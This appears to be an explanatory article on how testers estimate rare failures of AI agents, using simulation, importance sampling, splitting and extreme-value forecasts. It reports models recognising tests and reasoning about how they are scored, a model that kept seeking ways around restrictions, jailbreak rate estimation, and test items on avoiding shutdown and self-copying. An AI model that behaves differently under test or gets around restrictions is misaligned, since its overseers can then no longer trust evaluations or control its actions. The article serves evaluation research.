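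The search for new misbehaviour had one success, which was also retrospective. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of that model's simulated responses would have found it before release. It was the model's most common misaligned behaviour, so the result provides little evidence of whether an audit would find much rarer behaviour.

### Where the errors came from

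A forecast can be wrong because people bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. This replay started from the right requests, so any systematic difference from the actual rate came from the setting. The full error is then a product of two parts:

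actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / replay rate) × (replay rate / forecast).

The first part is the error from the environment, and the second is the error from the conversation openings. Suppose the actual rate is 20, the replayed rate is 10 and the forecast is 5. Each part is then 2, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 4. If the forecast were 20, the parts would be 2 and 1/2, and the forecast would be correct only because the two errors cancelled.

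For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was their software for generating responses, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, but the published forecasts do not reflect the fix. This result is encouraging because engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

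The choice of openings still matters. Misbehaviour rates under a single model often varied more over time than they did between successive models, so openings from the most recent weeks may give better forecasts than those from a longer period. However, OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during that time.

Outside auditors do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. An auditor could use such estimates to tell common problems from uncommon ones, at least for a chatbot.

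### Simulating the tools

Past requests are harder to replay when the agent acts through tools. The company could replay a customer's request to merge two accounts, but the accounts have probably changed since she made it. If the new agent has access to the live database, it might delete a real record during the test.

One solution is a *tool simulator*, a second language model that stands in for the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes the reply that the real tool would have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulator four aids:

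- the original session, so that a repeated command gets the original reply, including any error or timeout;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands that need no outside connection;
- a searchable database of commands and replies from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services, to look up what a request would have returned.

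To measure realism, the researchers showed another model two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of trials without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This means that simulated sessions look real to one judge, which the researchers had tuned alongside the simulator, but not that agents fail equally often in simulated and real sessions. Replaying GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself is a more direct check, and it produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. The original session is less useful to the simulation when a new agent takes a different path from the old one, because it then contains few matching commands. Those may also be the sessions where a new kind of failure is most likely.

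For the records agent, a small omission from the simulator could hide the target event. In session B, a tool simulator would return a message that the account was closed, and nothing more would happen unless an engineer knew about the nightly purge job and included it. No real record disappears in a simulation, so the grader would have to decide whether the agent's commands would have destroyed one.

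### Whether the model can recognise the test

A realistic mix of requests can still give a misleading rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training run in which measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. One remedy, according to the survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, is to make tests more like real use.

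Models seem to rarely recognize replayed conversations as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test sessions as tests, depending on the group, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. The conventional tests had obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

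A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly stated that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of sessions from such tests and 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would check or score its work, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*, in 62% to 76% of the alignment-test sessions and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

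These results come from one model in ordinary chat. The records agent's company would have to repeat the comparison with that agent, because a nearly empty database or a customer called "Test User" could reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

### What a single response leaves out

Deployment simulation regenerates only one response, because the user wrote the next message in reply to the old model and it would no longer fit. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. This may not hold for agents whose mistakes build up over a session.

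One response from the records agent can include several tool calls, so the method could catch an agent that deletes an account immediately after an ambiguous request. It would miss some failures that take more than one response. Suppose the new agent often asks, "Shall I tidy up the old one?" A customer agrees, thinking of an old phone number, and the agent deletes her old account in its next response. The old agent never asked that question, so no saved opening contains the customer's answer, and the replay never reaches the deletion.

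A persistent agent can also reach situations its predecessor never did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for long periods. In limited internal use, the model failed in ways the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length of real sessions as well as their content.

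### Simulated users

To simulate more than one response, a tester needs someone or something to play the customer, usually another language model. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, this model receives the customer's goal, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and any constraints. It writes the customer's messages in reply to the agent. The agent looks up information and changes a database, and at the end a program compares the database with the expected result.

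Simulated customers tend to be easier to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks with 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as the customer, in up to 77.8% of tasks. Of the people's messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% when GPT-4o played the customer. People also gave less information at once and were more likely to complain.

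The agent's failures also have different causes with simulated customers than with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a similar comparison. They examined 45 failed conversations of each type and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5% with people. Most of the other failures with people began when the customer misunderstood the task or was ambiguous. This matters for the records agent because a deletion may depend on an ambiguous reply such as "Yes, get rid of the old one", where a simulated customer may supply the account number.

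Results also depend on which model plays the customer and which people it simulates. In the same study, changing the simulating model moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Averaged across levels of task difficulty, the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with real ones by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Even perfect simulated customers would produce some gap, because the researchers sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and unusually good or bad results tend to move toward the average when repeated. That effect does not explain why the gap was so much larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

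Studies from 2025 had already raised doubts about simulated users. According to Seshadri and colleagues, Lu and colleagues found that the actions of simulated shoppers differed substantially from records of real online shopping. Zhou and colleagues report that Naous and colleagues found that better assistants do not make better simulated users, while Dou and colleagues got closer to human ratings by giving the simulator a profile of the user. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites another 2025 result, that agents perform markedly worse when researchers train the simulated user to be more realistic.

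Training simulated users on real messages seems more promising than relying on instructions alone. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared seven simulated users with 1,000 real chats. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators that relied on instructions wrote between 309 and 2,102, while a model trained on real users' messages wrote 90 and was closer to people on most measures. That model had an advantage because some of the real chats came from the collection used to train it. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar pattern in search conversations. The simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real people, and further training closed a gap in behaviour that better instructions could not.

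Zhou and colleagues tried to improve the simulator's instructions using their own findings. Some behaviours became more human, but the simulator's overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Testers also can't rely on a model to judge which conversations look most human. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automated judge scored simulated users higher than the reference dialogues, 0.851 against 0.772, partly because its criteria favoured longer conversations.

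Simulated customers are still useful for finding failures and comparing versions of an agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. This smaller set can reveal a 14-point difference in success, but it is far too small to show whether a one-in-a-million deletion happens twice as often with real customers.

### Failures too rare to appear

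A simulation of realistic length can miss a rare failure. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1 million simulated ones. By the rule of three, raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million simulated conversations.

OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The records agent's rates are per session, so they must be converted before they can be compared with that limit. If each session has five responses, the feared rate of one in 100,000 sessions is one in 500,000 responses and the tolerated rate is one in 5 million, so both are too low for the method to measure.

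The accuracy results also come from much more frequent failures. The rarest of the 20 categories in GPT-5.4's real traffic occurred about once in 45,000 responses. Estimates that are off by a factor of two to five at that frequency may not be as accurate at one in 5 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, but this would still miss a failure that arises only when people use the new agent in ways that don't appear in the old conversations.

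## Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Oversampling risky sessions and correcting for the bias is an established statistical technique called *importance sampling*. The tester samples from an altered system in which the failure is common, then reweights the results to estimate how often it occurs in the original. *Splitting* keeps the original system but restarts the runs that came closest to failing. In 2026, several research groups adapted these techniques to language models. Both can cut the number of runs needed from millions to thousands, but only under conditions that agents often don't meet.

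### Importance sampling

Let x be a trajectory and P(x) the probability that the records agent produces it. Let F(x) be 1 if the trajectory contains the target event and 0 otherwise. The failure rate p is the sum of P(x)F(x) over all possible trajectories.

Plain testing runs the agent itself and takes the average of F. In importance sampling, the tester runs an altered agent, called the *proposal*, which produces trajectory x with probability Q(x). After N sessions, the estimate of p is

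(1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ)F(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

The ratio w is the *importance weight*. If the altered agent is 100,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular failing trajectory, each appearance of that trajectory counts as 1/100,000 of a failure.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals p on average. Trajectory x comes up with probability Q(x) and adds w(x)F(x), so its average contribution is Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × F(x). Q(x) cancels, leaving P(x)F(x), which sums to p over all trajectories. The *coverage condition* for this to work is that Q(x) is above zero for every failing trajectory the original agent could produce. If the altered agent can never produce one of those trajectories, the estimate leaves it out and is too low on average.

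Suppose the records agent deletes a record in one session per million, and the altered agent deletes one in one session in ten because every trajectory that includes a deletion has become 100,000 times as likely. A test of 1,000 sessions would contain about 100 deletions. Each has a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimate is one in a million, with a relative error of about 9.5%. Plain testing would take about 111 million sessions to be as precise.

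The ideal proposal would produce only failing trajectories, in the same proportions as the original agent's failures:

Q(x) = P(x)F(x)/p.

Every session would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single session would be enough to find p. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown p. But it shows that a good proposal makes failures frequent without changing how common each kind of failure is relative to the others.

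Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express both goals in a formula for the error. Let r be the share of the altered agent's sessions that fail. Let D be the variance of the failing sessions' weights, divided by the square of their average weight. After some rearrangement, the squared relative error is

[(1 + D)/r − 1]/N.

In the example, r is 0.1, and D is zero because all the weights are equal. If the alteration had favoured some kinds of deletion over others, D would be larger, possibly large enough to cancel the whole benefit.

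### Weights over a long session

The probability of a session is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The weight is therefore also a product, with one factor for each of the L actions:

w(x) = Π (from t = 1 to L) of P(action t | everything before it) / Q(action t | everything before it).

Customers' messages and tool results have probabilities too, but these cancel if both agents face the same customers and tools.

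Small differences between the agents compound as the factors are multiplied. Suppose the logarithm of each factor has a variance of 0.1, independently of the others, so the two agents' probabilities for an action typically differ by about 37%. Over 50 actions, the variances add up to 5. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is roughly normal, and the weight is roughly log-normal. For log-normal weights, 1 + D equals e raised to the total variance, so here it is e⁵, or about 148.

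The *effective sample size* expresses the loss as the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. For a set of failing runs it is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is about the number of runs divided by 1 + D. With these weights, 1,000 runs are worth about 7, even if every one of them contains a deletion. If sessions grew to 200 actions, a billion runs would be worth about two.

Altering the agent for only part of the session reduces the problem. If the agent behaves normally for 40 of its 50 actions, the factors for those 40 actions are exactly 1, and 1,000 runs count as about 370. But the tester has to know which ten actions matter.

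### Estimates from a steered model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to single answers. They first showed how much a small test can miss, by putting 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of the requests when it gave 10,000 random answers to each.

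For a proposal, the researchers shifted the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in a direction that makes the misbehaviour more common. A stronger shift produces more failures, but also more answers that the original model would almost never write, and these make the weights uneven. Two adjustments keep the steered model closer to the original:

- *Mixing* averages the two models' probabilities for each next token, the word fragment that a language model writes at each step. Anything the original can write then remains possible, so the coverage condition holds.
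- *Switching* has the steered model start the answer and the original finish it. Only the opening then adds to the variance of the weights.

The researchers used a tenth of the requests to find the settings closest to the ideal proposal, then applied those settings to all the requests. Their estimates from 1,000 steered answers per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 unsteered answers. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. In a smaller test on flattery and invented facts, steering helped most where the misbehaviour was rarest.

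Angell and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for the method when the rate of harmful answers is one in 1,000 than when it is one in 10,000. If plain sampling finds one harmful answer in 10,000, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000, which is too wide for a precise check of the steered estimate. Angell and colleagues also had to leave out the requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answers.

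Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording of a request. When another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it went from 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000. A tester of the records agent would have to repeat the estimate for many customer requests and average the results.

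All these tests used single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. Angell and colleagues give a formula for extending the method to conversations with a simulated user but have not tested it.

### Changing the model's parameters

The tester needs examples of the misbehaviour to find a direction for steering, but there may be none for a failure as rare as one in a million. *Iterative Unalignment*, Yang and colleagues' method, can start without examples. It makes the proposal by training a copy of the model.

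The training uses a substitute score that can rise before any failure has occurred. If the event is a certain word appearing in a text, the score can be the probability the model assigns to that word at each step. A penalty for departing from the original model keeps the importance weights from becoming too uneven, and the program strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls too low. After training, the tester draws fresh samples from the altered copy and reweights them as usual.

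To check estimates as low as one in a billion, the researchers needed events with a known probability. In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in a short text. They could calculate the event's probability by adding up the chance of that token at each step until it first appears. Every text contributes to this sum, even if the token never appears in it, so the reference values had standard errors of only about 1%.

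A method counted as successful if 95% of its repeated estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. The usual measure, squared relative error, penalizes underestimates too lightly. An estimate of zero has an error of only 1, while an estimate ten times the true value has an error of 81, even though an estimate of zero could lead a company to release a dangerous agent.

The table shows how many texts from GPT-2 Small this standard required. The first row is an average over ten events in 50-token texts, and each of the other rows covers one event in 10-token texts. The last column compares total computing time, including training.

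| Event | Probability | Plain sampling | Altered model | Gain with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given token | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92.4 million | 1,103 | 949× |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |

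For single tokens in this range of probability, the average gain stayed above 800-fold at each text length tested, even when the researchers tightened the standard from a factor of ten to about three. Results were easiest to verify in this setting. The gains were much smaller for events that require three words, which more closely resemble a failure that takes several steps. For common events, training took far more computation than it saved.

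It is hard to know how much of this would carry over to an agent. The two models tested, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2, have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most agents. The larger one needed about four times as many samples for single tokens in texts of the same length. A factor of ten also separates the records agent's tolerated and feared rates, so the company would need a stricter standard than the one in the table.

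### Failures that the proposal misses

A deletion has no single word to watch for, so the tester must choose a substitute score. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition for the failure. If the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then destroys data, the score could be the probability of a delete command. Some high-scoring sessions would be harmless, but they would only waste samples, which is much less damaging than using a score that misses a kind of failure.

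The records agent can also destroy a record by closing an account, as in session B, so a delete command is not a necessary condition for the failure. Suppose deletions by command happen in 0.5 sessions per million and deletions by closure in 9.5, so the true rate is the feared one in 100,000. The tester trains a proposal that raises deletions by command to one session in ten but leaves deletions by closure as rare as before.

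In 1,000 sessions, the tester would see about 100 deletions by command. Their weights would average 5 in a million, so the estimated rate would be 0.5 in a million, half the tolerated rate. There is less than a 1% chance that a deletion by closure would appear in those sessions. If one appeared, its weight would be about 1, and the estimate would jump to about 1 in 1,000. The average estimate over endlessly repeated tests would still be correct, but in more than 99 tests out of 100, the tester would conclude that the agent is safe.

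The effective sample size cannot reveal this problem because it is calculated only from the failures that appeared. If the alteration multiplied the probability of every deletion by command by the same factor, the 100 deletions would have identical weights and a perfect effective sample size of 100, even if another kind of failure never appeared. Yang and colleagues warn that unobserved kinds of failure can make the true error arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

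One precaution against large weights is to run the original agent in some of the sessions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for control systems such as adaptive cruise control. If each session uses the original agent with probability m, every trajectory is at least m times as likely as under the original agent alone, so no weight can exceed 1/m, which is 2 when m is one half.

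Because the weights are bounded, Dietrich and colleagues can also calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Let β be the accepted chance of error and V the sample variance of the weighted results, counting each harmless session as zero. With confidence 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3m(N − 1)).

The researchers tested this limit in a braking simulation after mapping which starting conditions were dangerous. It approached the true failure rate faster than the standard binomial limit did.

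For the records agent, at 95% confidence with m at one half, the last term is about 17/N. Even if the other terms are zero, it takes 17 million sessions to bring the total below one in a million, while plain testing needs 3 million clean sessions. A sharper formula would help only to a limited extent, because if the tester has not made closures more common, only ordinary sessions provide evidence about them, and ruling them out takes as many of those as a plain test does. Importance sampling lets testers measure the kinds of failure that the proposal amplifies with fewer runs, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to show that there are no others.

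### Splitting a failure into stages

Splitting treats a rare event as a chain of less rare stages. If every failure has to pass through stages 1 to k in order, its probability is

p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage k | stage k − 1).

For the records agent, the first stage might be a customer asking about duplicate accounts. The agent then decides that one account must be deleted, asks the customer an unclear question, gets an unclear answer, takes it as consent, and deletes an account that has no backup. If each of these six stages has a probability of 0.1, given the ones before it, the probability of all six is one in a million.

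The tester begins with 1,000 ordinary sessions, of which about 100 reach the first stage. The tester saves each of those sessions at that point and restarts it from there about ten times, for another 1,000 runs. About 100 of these reach the second stage, and the process repeats. The restarted runs differ because the model picks its words partly at random and customers and tools vary. Finally, the tester multiplies the six measured shares.

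In the ideal case, where the runs at each stage are independent, the squared relative error of one stage is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Six stages add up to 0.054, for a relative error of about 23%. The whole procedure takes 6,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 18.5 million to be as precise. The number of runs grows slowly as the event gets rarer. An event with a probability of one in a billion takes nine stages and 9,000 runs, with a relative error of 28%.

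Real errors are larger, because runs that restart from the same session share its history. If all the final deletions descend from two or three of the original sessions, the test provides much less information than the same number of independent runs would. The tester can see the extra error by repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the results.

Splitting can also miss some kinds of failure. A deletion by closure never passes through the stage where the agent decides to remove an account, so the tester would discard that session early. Even if all six shares were accurate, their product would leave out every such deletion.

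### Measuring closeness to failure

Instead of naming stages, a tester can score each run by how close it came to failing, though a good score is hard to find. *Subset simulation*, a form of splitting that engineers use to study structural failures, sets each threshold so that about a tenth of the runs reach it. It then makes small random changes to the inputs of those runs, tries the new inputs from the beginning, and keeps a change only if the run still reaches the threshold. The tester therefore doesn't have to restart a run from the middle.

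*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) derives the score from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. It uses a neural network to convert the examples into lists of numbers, then scores each new case by its position relative to the known failures.

The researchers first tested SCARCE on images of handwritten digits, altering them slightly at random and estimating how often a classifier would misread them. The true rate was about 4 in 1,000. Standard subset simulation estimated 9.6 in 1,000, while the SCARCE estimates had an average error 400 to 500 times smaller. But plain sampling can easily measure a failure rate of 4 in 1,000, and the researchers used it to find the true rate.

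Their second test was on *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. A second model wrote the attacks, a third judged the answers, and SCARCE used the judge's internal activations to score closeness. When between one in 1,000 and one in 10 users were attackers, its estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the test cannot show that SCARCE is accurate to within 2.6%.

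The jailbreaks in this test were also rare only because the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate, which was 5% to 25%, by a small assumed share of attackers. But the deletion the company fears may be rare even among the requests that can cause it.

SCARCE also needs labelled failures to correct its score. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack but kept the old correction, the error was about 42%. Recalibrating with labelled examples of the new style reduced it to 2.9%. A company that has never seen its agent delete a record would have no labelled examples of that failure to use for calibration.

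Under certain assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the method's estimate ever reaches 20 times the true probability. This statistical guarantee limits overestimates but not underestimates, which matter more in a safety test.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, a program that estimates how often a random prompt makes a model write an extremely long or repetitive answer. It needs only the model's replies. Length and repetition are easy to score by degree, since a reply of 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 800 is. A list of 200 random numbers determines each prompt's 40 tokens, so RARETRAP can make a related prompt by changing the numbers slightly.

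The researchers tested ten models with public parameters and two closed ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000. Using 3,700 prompts, they estimated that a reply had a 3.4 in 10,000 chance of reaching 20,000 tokens. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced about one such reply. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, using 1,900 prompts.

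Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four setups where failures were more frequent. In each setup, the average estimate from five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They do not claim to have shown that RARETRAP is accurate for much rarer events.

The probabilities also depend heavily on where the random prompts come from. For one Nemotron model, the chance of an overlong reply was 54.5% with prompts based on its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts based on another model's. Customers do not write random strings of tokens, so neither figure predicts the rate in real use. RARETRAP is better suited to comparing models on the same prompts.

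Small changes to an input may never lead from one kind of failure to another. Yang and colleagues tested a related method by Dorman and colleagues, which changes a text step by step, guided by a score. The method was accurate for moderately rare events but found no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 1.38 times the computing budget of Iterative Unalignment.

### Applying the methods to agents

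None of these studies estimated the failure rate of an agent that uses tools. For the records agent, the choice of method depends first on what the company can see and change.

Importance sampling requires the probability of everything the agent writes, under both the original and the altered model. Companies that sell access to closed models typically hide most or all of these probabilities, and they do not let customers shift the model's activations. If the records agent runs on a closed model, only the model's developer could use the methods of Angell and colleagues or Yang and colleagues. Even the developer would get very uneven weights if the agent reasons at length before each action, because each weight includes a factor for every token of reasoning.

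The company could instead alter the parts of the test it controls. Suppose the search tool times out in one session in 1,000, and the company suspects that timeouts lead to deletions. It can make the simulated tool time out in half of all test sessions and give each session with a timeout a weight of 1/500. The agent is the same in the test and in real use, so its probabilities cancel and the company doesn't need to know them. This helps only with causes the company has thought of and whose real frequency it knows.

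Splitting works without token probabilities, but the tester must be able to return a session to an earlier moment. Copying the conversation is easy, but the tester must also restore the customer's record, the agent's files and permissions, and any scheduled jobs exactly. Otherwise a deletion in one restarted run could change what happens in the next. The tester can't recall an email that has reached a real customer, so the runs have to take place in a simulated environment, and any mistakes in the simulated tools will affect the estimate.

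Choosing a score is also difficult because a deletion has no natural equivalent of length. The company could count the steps the agent has taken toward a deletion, but many sessions would then have the same score. Eshra and colleagues note that such ties can bias methods that choose their thresholds automatically. Fixed stages avoid this bias because the tester measures the share of runs that actually pass each one.

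An unconfirmed attempt to delete a record or close an account would make a useful stage. In the earlier example, the database blocks 99 of every 100 such attempts, so a deletion rate of one in a million means an attempt rate of one in 10,000. A plain test of a million sessions would contain about 100 attempts and measure their rate to within about 10%. Only about one of those attempts would succeed, which is too few to measure how often the database fails to block them. But the tester can restart the sessions shortly before each attempt and produce thousands more attempts with little extra computation. The tester can also use the attempt rate from the plain test to check importance sampling or a longer chain of stages, because a method that gets the attempt rate badly wrong is unlikely to get the deletion rate right.

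### Red-teaming and estimation

*Red-teaming* means searching for ways to make a system fail. Like importance sampling, it concentrates on sessions where failure is likely, but it doesn't record how much the search raised the probability of failure. So it can show that a failure is possible, and often how it happens, but not how frequent it is.

Suppose a red team finds a wording that makes the records agent delete an account without confirmation in 30% of runs. If one customer in 300,000 writes something similar, there is one such deletion per million sessions, the tolerated rate. If one customer in 30,000 does, there are ten per million, the feared rate. The red team would get the same result in both cases. A red team that finds nothing has not established a low rate either, because it may have searched in the wrong places.

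Red-teaming still helps with estimation because it can reveal kinds of failure that a proposal or a list of stages would otherwise leave out. If a red-teamer had noticed that closing an account eventually deletes it, the tester could have made closures more common too, and the estimate would not have been twenty times too low.

Estimation can also help a company decide which of the red team's findings to fix first. In a well-covered sample from an altered agent, the failures that account for most of the total weight are the ones the original agent is most likely to produce. These may be quite different from the failures a red team finds most quickly.

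## Forecasting failures at a larger scale of use

The methods in the previous section measure a rare failure by producing it many times. Sometimes a tester has only a small test with no failures and needs to predict the worst result among many more queries. If 1,000 queries all get safe answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate, which is little help to a company expecting 100,000 queries. A forecast therefore needs to account for how close each query came to failing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) adds that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test, which is another reason to forecast them.

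### Elicitation probability

The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that the model's answer to it contains the behaviour in question. Answers to the same query vary because the model samples its words at random. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% looks safe 99 times out of 100.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast three quantities:

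- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million. The worst-query risk is one in a million, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If instead one query always produces the behaviour and the others never do, both risks are 100%. The average failure rate is one in a million in either case.

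### A straight line through the highest scores

The method comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three patterns after rescaling. The *Gumbel* pattern applies when large values become rarer roughly exponentially. Of the other two, one applies when large values become rarer much more slowly, and the other applies when values have a fixed upper limit.

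Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score with no upper limit, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p).

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)).

At high scores, the inner exponential is close to zero. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is about ε when ε is small, log S(ψ) is about −ψ/β + μ/β, which is a straight line:

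log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with language-model training, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as training increases. The analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

To fit the line, the tester ranks the m test queries by score and estimates the share above the i-th highest as i/(m + 1). Ordinary least squares on the ten highest scores then gives a and b. The score that one query in n exceeds satisfies log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b, so

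ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The forecast probability is exp(−e^(−ψ(n))). The published formula has log n − b, but the minus sign doesn't follow from the previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum use log n + b.

In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores run from about the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000. If the elicitation probabilities at those two points are 0.06% and 1.1%, the scores there are about −2.0 and −1.5. If the scores between them lie on a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score, which gives a = −4.6 and b = −13.8.

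| Rarity of the query | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 0.0 | 37% | Forecast |

With the published sign, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be 99.6% instead of 19%.

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. A probability of 50% corresponds to a score of 0.37, and about one query in 5.4 million exceeds that score. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw a random elicitation probability for each query, taking common values from the test and rarer ones from the line. If the line in this example held for all queries, the average elicitation probability would be about 62 in a million. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would then have a 94% chance of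 showing no failures, while 100,000 queries would produce about six. More than a third of those failures would come from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, another model wrote 100,000 queries designed to obtain the answer. The researchers divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so they could compare each forecast with a known result. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both, and usually measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information.

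For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a bell curve, which they call the log-normal baseline, to all the test scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The "misaligned choices" come from multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model elsewhere. For these questions, they varied the developer's instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the user's query.

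| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful information | 0.80 | 3.7 |
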